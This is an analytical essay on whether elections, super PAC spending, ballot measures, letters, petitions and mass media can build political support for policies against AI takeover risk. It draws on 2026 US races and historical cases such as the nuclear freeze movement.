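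Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read articles about catastrophic AI risk. Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI, which is the belief a campaign against AI takeover most needs to change. The main experiment, with another 718 people, compared texts that described AI in human terms, such as how it "thinks", with texts that avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference, so campaigners probably needn't worry much about it.

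### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

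Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift, because people chose between seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

The talk mostly moved people who were new to the subject:

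| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This fits Ruthenis's claim that persuasion works best on people hearing the argument for the first time. The fall among experts comes from only two people, but other evidence also suggests experts are hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* reports that reading AI safety texts made AI experts slightly more concerned, but the increase was too small to rule out chance.

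The Harvard audience was very different from the electorate. Its members had chosen to attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and nearly half said they already knew a great deal about the subject or were experts. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%, while the median American in Coleman and colleagues' study put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. The results also exclude about half the audience, who skipped one or both surveys.

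Without a control group, the study also can't separate the talk's effect from a wish to agree with the speaker, who was one of the paper's two authors. The answers were anonymous, which reduces this problem a little. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, but if the change faded as fast as it did in the chatbot experiments, the average rise of about 6 points would have shrunk to 2 or 3 by then.

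### A canvasser's account from New York

A volunteer for Alex Bores, a state legislator who ran in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, found voters surprisingly willing to talk about AI. The volunteer had about 160 hours of canvassing experience and had worked around five shifts for Bores. About 90% of the voters who stopped had the full conversation, which included phrases such as "we could lose control over it". In earlier campaigns, the volunteer had never seen an issue get this kind of response.

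The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour, meaning ones that made the voter at least 15% more likely to support Bores. If that means 15 percentage points, an hour of canvassing produced at least 0.6 to 1.2 extra votes. This is possible in a primary, but the 15% was the volunteer's own guess, and nobody compared these voters with similar people who hadn't stopped to talk. The result of the primary can't show how many votes the conversations added either.

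Voters may also have meant something ordinary by "losing control". One critic pointed out that companies, governments and employers decide how most AI is used, and that ordinary people have no say. A voter who agrees that "we" are losing control may be thinking of a boss who bought new software. The critic compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who hears astronomers complain about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships, when they are complaining about people who do.

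The volunteer replied that UFO enthusiasts and astronomers can still campaign together for better telescopes. Similarly, people with different fears can support the same safety tests. This is a good answer for a moderate law, but a weaker one for a long international slowdown. Canvassers could find out which fear people have by asking them what losing control would look like.

### What 100,000 conversations might achieve

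A campaign that used online adverts to recruit 100,000 people to talk to a chatbot about AI risk would spend about $370,000 if each conversation cost about $3.70, as it did with Chen and colleagues' adverts.

The high estimate is based on the 21-point effect of the open conversation about basic income and the assumption that 40% of it lasts a month, as Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests. The low estimate is based on Chen and colleagues' 13-point effect, which fell to about 5 points after five weeks. It also allows for effects being smaller in real life than in a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advert, and the median answer was 14%.

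| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | 13 points | 21 points |
| Effect after about a month | 5 points | 8.4 points |
| Share that survives outside a survey | 14% | 100% |
| Lasting effect | 0.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Opinions changed | 700 | 8,400 |
| Cost of each changed opinion | about $530 | $44 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of 12, mostly because of the 14% figure, which is a guess about adverts and may not apply to chatbots. The experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%. At 1%, the campaign would change 50 opinions, at a cost of $7,400 each.

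Whether chatbots are better value than adverts also depends on a guess about how much of each one's effect would survive in real life. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video adverts. But they assumed that 1% of the adverts' effect would survive and that all of the chatbot's would. If 14% of the adverts' effect survived, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Volunteers would avoid the advertising bill, but at eight conversations an hour they would need 12,500 hours to reach 100,000 people.

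If newly persuaded voters follow the pattern in The Argument's poll, only about one in 50 would start to treat AI as a priority, or about 170 people on the high estimate and 14 on the low one. Even 8,400 changed opinions would be too few to show up in a national poll. They could matter if all those voters lived in one congressional district, because a few thousand votes can decide a House primary.

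## Candidates, campaign money and ballot measures

Persuaded voters can affect policy through elections in three ways:

- They help to choose who holds office. A legislator who already worries about AI takeover needs no persuading, and can write bills and recruit colleagues.
- They teach other politicians what to hope for or fear. If a legislator loses after a well-funded attack, colleagues may avoid the position that provoked it. If allies come to the rescue, colleagues may copy it.
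- They sometimes decide a question directly. In many American states and towns, voters can pass or reject a law themselves through a ballot measure.

### How outside groups pay for campaigns

In 2022 a donor could give a candidate for Congress at most $5,800 for the primary and general election together. There is no limit on independent spending, which means paying for adverts, leaflets or canvassing for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. A super PAC is a political committee that exists to do this. It can raise and spend unlimited amounts, but it can't give money to candidates.

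Super PACs have to report their donors, though sometimes only after the vote. Donors who want more privacy can give to a nonprofit, which can fund a super PAC without naming them. The two largest AI campaign-funding networks each have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has a nonprofit called Public First Action and three PACs (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). Its rival, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws.

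### Carrick Flynn in Oregon, 2022

Carrick Flynn, who had co-founded a research group on AI policy, ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district with preventing pandemics as his first priority. Most of the money behind him came from Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. According to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022), Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million on Flynn, a record for a single PAC in a House primary. Justice Unites Us, a group started that April, spent another $846,000. Because it was so new, it didn't have to disclose until after the vote that the money came from Protect Our Future.

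Flynn came second of nine candidates with about 19% of the vote. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 38%. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) puts total spending at $1,217 per vote for Flynn and $101 per vote for Salinas. These averages don't show how many votes the money won. Few voters had heard of Flynn beforehand, so he might have done much worse without the adverts.

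*Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, by a supporter who gave the maximum donation, attributes Flynn's loss to his weak local ties and inexperience. Flynn grew up in the area but had moved back only in 2020. He had never held office and had voted in two of the previous 30 elections. Opponents and a local newspaper portrayed him as a tool of the cryptocurrency industry. Bankman-Fried also gave $1 million or $2 million each to several candidates with more political experience, and the same attack mostly failed against them. The supporter concludes that a record in local office would have protected Flynn from the attack. That's plausible, although those candidates may have been likely to win anyway.

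A local Democratic official who replied to the supporter thought the campaign had never explained who Flynn was. Voters sometimes saw three of Flynn's adverts in an hour of television and still asked the official what Flynn had done. Oregonians outside Flynn's family had made fewer than ten donations to his campaign, compared with over 750 to Salinas's. When Flynn seemed to be losing, Protect Our Future attacked Salinas with adverts that the official called clearly false. Those adverts could have helped her Republican opponent in November.

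Nobody in this debate thought voters had rejected pandemic preparedness. Flynn had written about superintelligence with Nick Bostrom, but his opponents didn't use that against him. The race is therefore better evidence of how voters respond to unknown candidates with one very rich donor than of whether they will support longtermist policy.

The official would rather have spent the money persuading Salinas to take up pandemic preparedness. When a reader asked for evidence that lobbying works better, the official cited experience in state politics, where new legislators have little power and committee chairs control what gets discussed. If Flynn had won, he would have been one new member in a House of 435.

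Research on campaign money also gives donors a reason for caution. A commenter quoted in *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* said researchers are sceptical that donations change many results, though less so for little-known candidates like Flynn. Some of Flynn's supporters also misread a prediction market that gave him and Salinas about a 50% chance each. They thought this meant the vote would be close and a small donation might decide it. But the market's traders may have had little idea who would win, and Salinas won by two to one.

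### Alex Bores in New York, June 2026

Unlike Flynn, Alex Bores had a political record. As a state legislator, he co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, before entering the Democratic primary in Manhattan.

He became the top target of Leading the Future. The network launched in August 2025 with over $100 million from technology executives and investors who wanted to resist AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. NPR (2026) reported that one early advert claimed laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First and other groups then spent heavily to defend him.

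By that time, Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul had got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the network still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. Defeating him couldn't change the law, but it could warn other legislators.

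According to Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, Leading the Future used its money to warn politicians that they would become targets if they pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know they could count on its help (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, promised that "no elected official will stand alone" when they back AI safeguards.

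Rogelberg counts every AI super PAC that took a side and puts the spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Other totals are lower because they leave some groups out. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts only the two main networks and finds $21.3 million. That matches $8.1 million from Leading the Future plus the $13.2 million that Citation Needed's *Public First* lists for Public First's Democratic arm. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, attributes about $15 million in spending to Public First, which may include an allied group's spending.

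Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. On election night he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Each side could find something encouraging in the result. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then carried him to "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework.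 Kovacevich thought Public First had failed too, because it had wanted to show it could elect a champion of AI regulation.

Calvin's explanation is hard to test. Candidates often rise in the polls as voters get to know them, and Bores had around $19 million of friendly adverts as well as the publicity from the attacks. The volunteer who found voters so willing to talk about losing control of AI was also working for him. If the attacks did help Bores, they were a poor way to frighten other legislators, but he still lost, and that alone might deter a cautious legislator.

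The two leading candidates largely agreed on AI, so the race could not have changed the way the district's representative votes on it much. Bores might have led efforts on AI safety, while Lasher would only have supported them. That difference could matter a lot if Segerie is right that only about three members of Congress push for safety even when it hurts them. Still, $19 million would probably affect votes in Congress more if groups spent it in races where the candidates disagree about AI.

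Two Utah contests on the same day gave mixed evidence on whether opposing the AI industry wins votes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate race after criticising AI super PACs. But Karianne Lisonbee lost to Representative Blake Moore after attacking him over a huge proposed data centre.

### Anthropic's money and its critics

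Anthropic is Public First's largest known backer. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that the company has given $40 million to Public First Action. It gave the first $20 million on the condition that the group use it to educate people about AI policy and not to influence elections. Anthropic's staff have also given their own money to Public First's super PACs, where the condition doesn't apply. Citation Needed lists about $3.2 million in staff donations, including $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

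The restriction on Anthropic's gift may have less effect than it seems. Suppose Public First Action had planned to spend $10 million from other donors on public education. It could pay for that with Anthropic's money instead and spend the other donors' $10 million on elections. Nobody outside the organisation can tell whether this happened, because it doesn't have to name its donors. Carson says its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X.

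Some critics suspect that Anthropic supports rules that would help its business. A large company can afford required tests and audits more easily than a small competitor, and Leading the Future's donors argue that regulation protects established firms. Public First can fairly reply that a law may be good for both Anthropic and the public. Still, voters have reason to look closely at a law when a company it would regulate has paid to promote it.

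The two networks also disagree less than their adverts might suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state laws, though Carson would accept an override as part of a comprehensive federal law.

Voters who dislike AI companies may not care which one funds Public First. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that also wants stronger regulation, says its goal is to "make AI money politically toxic". If it succeeds, Public First's support could hurt a candidate, much as cryptocurrency money hurt Flynn.

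### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and gained more than 40 seats in the House. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including their first in Kansas since 1932, according to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Four AI groups could point to results like these, from the main general-election races in Gage's guide:

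| Group | Who is behind it | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff, among others | All four Democrats won, four of five Republicans lost |
| Leading the Future | AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it chose, won safe seats and one Florida race |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists | All six candidates it opposed lost |
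| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado. Wiener wrote an early state bill to regulate advanced AI, so Congress will now have a member who knows the subject well, whether or not the adverts helped him win.

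Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican backed by Public First. Leading the Future had become cautious after the primaries. It spent most of its roughly $10 million for the general election on safe seats and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

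Reports of how much these groups spent vary widely. The largest figure, from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), includes the cryptocurrency industry's spending, which was far larger than the AI groups'.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, in primaries and the general election (White) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs alone, in 68 House and Senate contests (Stan, from White's tracker) |
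| $72.3 million | AI super PACs up to 6 November, from a different tracker run by Transformer (Gage) |
| $50.7 million | Public First and Leading the Future, in primaries only (Sledge) |
| $44 million | The same two networks, up to the end of June (CNBC) |

The two estimates for AI groups probably differ because the trackers include different committees and updated their records at different times. For example, official filings on 6 November showed only $3.2 million of the spending on Graham.

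Groups that wanted more safeguards spent $44.4 million of the $72.3 million, and groups that wanted lighter rules spent the other $27.9 million. The Bores race accounts for much of the gap.

### What the win rates prove

A super PAC can get a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which AI groups took as a model, claimed success in about 92% of its 2026 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

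Both AI networks mostly back incumbents, who seldom lose, and this gave them an advantage in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future had supported in completed primaries had won. Public First's candidates had won all their primaries except the one in New York.

Public First's results in November look like what we would expect if its adverts had no effect. The Democrats it backed won in an excellent year for Democrats, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. If support from a safety group had been decisive, more of those Republicans should have won.

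Every candidate that Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance opposed lost, but this is weak evidence that their spending changed the results, because the groups could choose opponents who were already in trouble. The 11 defeats involved only ten people, since both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a bad year for the party. If each of those nine had a 90% chance of losing whatever the groups spent, and the races were otherwise independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time (0.9<sup>9</sup>). If each had a 75% chance of losing, all nine would lose about 8% of the time.

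The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat had nothing to do with the swing against Republicans. His loss is the most interesting result for Guardrails Alliance, but a single race can't show that the group's money caused it.

Ohio shows that a huge budget doesn't guarantee a win. Cryptocurrency groups spent over $64 million to help Husted keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but Brown won. Two years earlier, Fairshake had claimed credit when Brown lost. We can't tell from either result how many votes the spending changed, because both elections also had a strong national trend and well-known candidates.

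Another problem with White's overall tally is that it treats rival groups as one side. By the morning after the election, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result. One of the nine losing candidates was a Republican in Alabama whom Public First had helped because it wanted more AI regulation.

AI super PACs could measure their own effect much better. A group could leave a random selection of neighbourhoods out of a leaflet or online advertising campaign, then compare their official vote counts with those in the other neighbourhoods. This wouldn't work for an advert shown across a whole television market. If the campaign works, the group would also lose some votes in the neighbourhoods it left out. And a group that expects to take credit for winning has little reason to find out that its campaign didn't work.

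### How many voters were thinking about AI

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. More voters said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*).

The figure is surprisingly high, given how few people named AI as their main concern before the election. In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, less than 0.5% of voters chose AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

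These results are compatible because the exit poll let people name several factors, while the New York Times question allowed only one. The 56% figure doesn't measure how many people would have voted differently without the issue. A lifelong Democrat could call AI a major factor but would have voted for every Democrat on the ballot anyway.

Carson argues that a small group is enough if it cares intensely, since politics involves "stitching together intense voters". Such a group can matter in a close race. If one voter in 200 changes sides, the margin moves by one percentage point, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. But this only counts voters who would otherwise have voted for the other side, and the polls don't show how many of those there were.

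Campaigns evidently thought the issue could win votes. The Democratic committee for House elections can't plan privately with super PACs, so it publishes messages online for them to use. Its messages for almost half of the key battleground races mentioned AI or data centres, often to attack Republicans over tax breaks for developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, just ahead of crime. According to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran adverts against technology companies or data centres.

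This is better evidence than a super PAC's claims afterwards, because campaigns were spending their own money and wanted to win. But campaigns can misjudge what works, and most of these adverts were about bills and corporate power. One rare exception was a Montana advert in which Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

Many of the AI groups' adverts were about healthcare, living costs or corruption, without mentioning AI, presumably because the groups thought those issues would win more votes. A candidate who wins this way may still support AI safety in office. But the victory doesn't show that voters wanted that, and the new legislator has less reason to fear that they will punish a change of position.

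### Local votes on data centres

Voters had their most direct say on AI through local ballot measures on data centres. Gage counts 41 of them in ten states, and the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures banned data centres, and others paused construction or set conditions. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, restricted large developers that want tax breaks.

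A good year for Democrats can't easily explain such consistent results across so many places, especially as Republican voters also turned against data centres. The results also fit the rise in local opposition that the Annenberg surveys found over the summer. But a national vote on a similar question would probably have been closer, because questions tend to reach local ballots where a developer has already proposed a project or opponents have organised.

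The results are also very weak evidence of what people think about extinction. A resident can oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity prices and still want AI to improve as fast as possible. Another might fear AI takeover but vote for the data centre because the town needs the tax revenue. To find out how many voters had concerns beyond local effects, a pollster could ask whether they would accept the same data centre in another state.

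If enough local bans on data centres slow AI down, the motives behind them matter less. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. A delay on that scale might give governments and safety researchers more time. But developers could build elsewhere, and a ban on new buildings doesn't restrict what companies do with the chips they already have. Such bans also give the United States nothing to offer China in exchange for slowing down.

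Ballot measures could do more for safety if they covered how companies test their models. A town can't usefully regulate that, but a state can, and in about half of the states citizens can put a proposed law on the ballot themselves. Organisers would first have to collect many signatures, and the companies would have plenty of time to prepare a campaign against the measure. The United States has no national referendum, so this route can't produce a federal law or a treaty.

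### How politicians may read the results

Politicians have to decide what the election meant without waiting for a careful study. If they believe voters punished candidates allied with the AI industry, they may support regulation even if that belief is mostly wrong.

The cryptocurrency industry benefited from this kind of belief. After Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows the dollar. Lawmakers may have had other reasons to pass it, but White thinks that much of the industry's influence came from politicians' fear of its money, and that Brown's return has weakened that fear.

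Hashim similarly argues that AI didn't decide most people's votes, but that members of Congress will now be less afraid of Leading the Future. The morning after the election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and government approval for the most powerful models. If Democrats ended up with 56 Senate seats, they would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require.

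President Trump would still have to sign the law. Hashim thought the defeat might make him more willing, but two weeks later Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. If he vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which would take many more Republican votes.

Democrats may also disagree about which law to pass. Irwin, Hashim and Ford point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that many kinds of Democrats won and that they agree on little about AI. They expect voters in 2028 to judge the party on whether its AI policies have improved voters' daily lives. A legislator who accepts that will probably start with electricity bills and jobs, because voters can see a difference there, whereas few would notice a test that kept a dangerous model from escaping.

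Politicians are most likely to draw the lesson that they should campaign against data centres, which they can do without mentioning loss of control. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026), whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, gives two examples of such campaigns. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate halt to new data centres. In Ohio, Brown called Husted "the face of data centers".

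Public First's results may lead a Republican who is thinking of sponsoring an AI safety bill in 2027 to doubt that the group's support would help much. Public First had promised to protect politicians of either party who supported AI safeguards, but four of its five main Republican candidates lost, probably because of the national swing rather than their views on AI. Such doubts matter because a law would need Republican votes in the Senate.

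## Letters, petitions, protest and mass media between elections

The next regular federal election is in November 2028, so anyone who wants Congress to act on AI in 2027 has to influence its current members. Letters and calls show a legislator that some people in the district care enough to make an effort. A petition shows how many people agree, though signing takes little effort. Protests give journalists something to report. Books, films and adverts reach people who weren't looking for information about AI risk, and a few of them may then write to legislators, sign petitions or join protests.

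Campaigns can easily count signatures, views and meetings, and they often publish the totals, but it is much harder to find out whether this activity changed an opinion or a law.

### Letters and calls to legislators

The evidence is best for constituent contact, because researchers have randomly chosen which legislators hear from voters. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan found that emails from supporters of an anti-smoking bill made New Hampshire legislators substantially more likely to vote for it. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole estimated that phone calls about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan raised a legislator's chance of supporting it by about 12 percentage points.

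At that rate, calls to 25 undecided members would win about three votes, which can decide a close bill. But Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the estimate is imprecise, and no rich industry opposed the anti-bullying bill. Members of Congress also get far more mail than state legislators. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect.

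Contacting legislators may matter because they know little about what their voters think. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron found in 2018 that state politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, perhaps partly because conservatives contacted them more. Legislators who receive few letters about AI may similarly conclude that few voters care about it.

Messages that take more effort also seem to have more influence. In surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation, over nine in ten congressional staff said individually written emails would have some influence on an undecided member, while only a little over half said so of identical form emails. Staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to constituents, but less reason to invent a difference between the two kinds of email.

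### ControlAI and the superintelligence bills

ControlAI, the group whose employee prompted hearings in Canada, combines constituent contact with private briefings. According to its *Superintelligent AI*, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. Over 125 British lawmakers and over 30 Canadian ones support its campaign, and the group attributes this support partly to thousands of messages from the public. Its online tool lets people email, call or send a letter to their representatives in one to three minutes. This ease brings in far more messages, but legislators may take each one less seriously.

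These totals don't show how much the messages added to the effect of the briefings. ControlAI could find out by randomly choosing which undecided lawmakers' constituents to ask for messages first, then comparing how many lawmakers in each group sign up.

Some of its supporters have gone further than signing. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence in Britain. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it. Their letter, published by ControlAI, also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure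 that gives a backbencher a few minutes to propose a law, and such bills seldom pass without the government's help.

The American bill from Bernie Sanders, co-written by Representative Greg Casar, followed two weeks later. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until guidelines are in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed the British letter, whereas Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, described the American bill as a project of one wing of one party. A campaign that wants the bill to pass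 needs letters from Republican districts more than a larger national total.

### Statements and petitions

Both bills resemble the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

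A list like that makes it safer for a politician to take up the subject, because opponents can't easily dismiss it as the concern of one party or a few eccentrics. The list isn't evidence that the statement caused the bills, which came after 11 months of rapid AI progress and several alarming incidents. A legislator also can't tell from worldwide signatures how many local voters care. A newer petition, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, tries to fix this by asking for a postcode, so that the organisers can send each signature to the signer's own representative.

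Team Human says the online creators leading it have over 300 million subscribers combined. Many people subscribe to more than one of them, and many subscribers will never see the petition, so the figure is an upper limit on the petition's reach and doesn't measure support.

Organisations can also sign on behalf of their members. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Such groups already have mailing lists, meetings and relationships with politicians, which a new movement would need years to build. But a union that endorses a declaration may do nothing more, so getting one union to ask its members to call Congress matters more than the number of endorsements.

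### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is the best historical test of mass pressure over an existential risk. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, suggested that peace groups unite behind the demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Many of these groups had wanted America to stop alone, but Forsberg thought most Americans would support a halt that applied to both sides.

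The plan was to win over peace groups first, then large organisations such as churches and unions, then the general public, and only after that to enter electoral politics. Impatient supporters put the freeze on local ballots in western Massachusetts in November 1980 anyway, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how quickly the movement then grew:

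| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1982 | 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze |
| June 1982 | Nearly a million people rallied in New York |
| Autumn 1982 | Freeze measures passed in nine of ten states and all but three of the cities and counties that voted |
| Spring 1983 | The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution |
| 1984 | The Democrats put the freeze in their presidential platform |

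The campaign also collected more than 2.3 million signatures. Outrider's *Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that some 18 million Americans voted on the freeze in 1982 and 60% supported it. Polls that year and the next found about 72% support. Support in the vote was about 12 points lower, even though the movement was strongest in the northern and western states and probably chose friendly places to hold votes. Campaigners who plan a ballot measure on AI should expect a similar gap between their polls and the vote.

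All this support didn't produce a freeze. The Senate rejected the resolution, and President Reagan, who opposed a freeze, easily won re-election in 1984 against a candidate who supported one. Many voters evidently agreed with the freeze but cared more about something else, or trusted Reagan to handle the Soviet Union. Polls had found that as many as eight in ten Americans doubted the Soviets would honour a freeze, much as voters now doubt that China would stop. News coverage fell rapidly after 1983, and the movement shrank.

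The freeze movement may have had more effect on Congress. Cockburn and Ridgeway's *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983) credits it with a vote in December 1982 that held up money for the MX, a new nuclear missile. They call this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on a major weapons programme. But Congress only delayed the money, and later paid for some of the missiles.

### *The Day After*

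On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. Estimates of its audience range from over 80 million (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986, *Before and after the day after*) to about 100 million (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). More than half of American adults watched it. By comparison, 80,000 Hours' very successful film about *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views.

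Activists organised viewing parties and candlelit vigils, hoping the film would bring people into the movement. Conservatives feared that it would spread panic. Neither happened on a large scale. Hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. The film upset some children, but others asked when it was supposed to be scary. Two families who appeared on a news programme, one for the freeze and one against, each came away more certain of its existing view. Overpeck reports that a George Washington University poll found no change in support for the freeze. In another poll, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after watching, and fewer thought a war was likely.

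Other researchers questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial changes in how much people thought about nuclear war, how likely they considered it and whether they intended to do something about it. Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, presumably because they had heard the weeks of argument about the film.

So the film seems to have made people think more about nuclear war without changing what they wanted the government to do. That may still have helped a movement that already had 72% support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites the film as a success, but its lesson for AI is less encouraging than that suggests. A film that half of adults watch may still not win support for a particular policy, and the controversy around it may matter as much as the film itself.

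### Whether the movement changed Reagan's policy

Reagan came to office planning a large nuclear build-up, and some of his officials claimed that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging shelters. By 1987 he had signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about why he changed.

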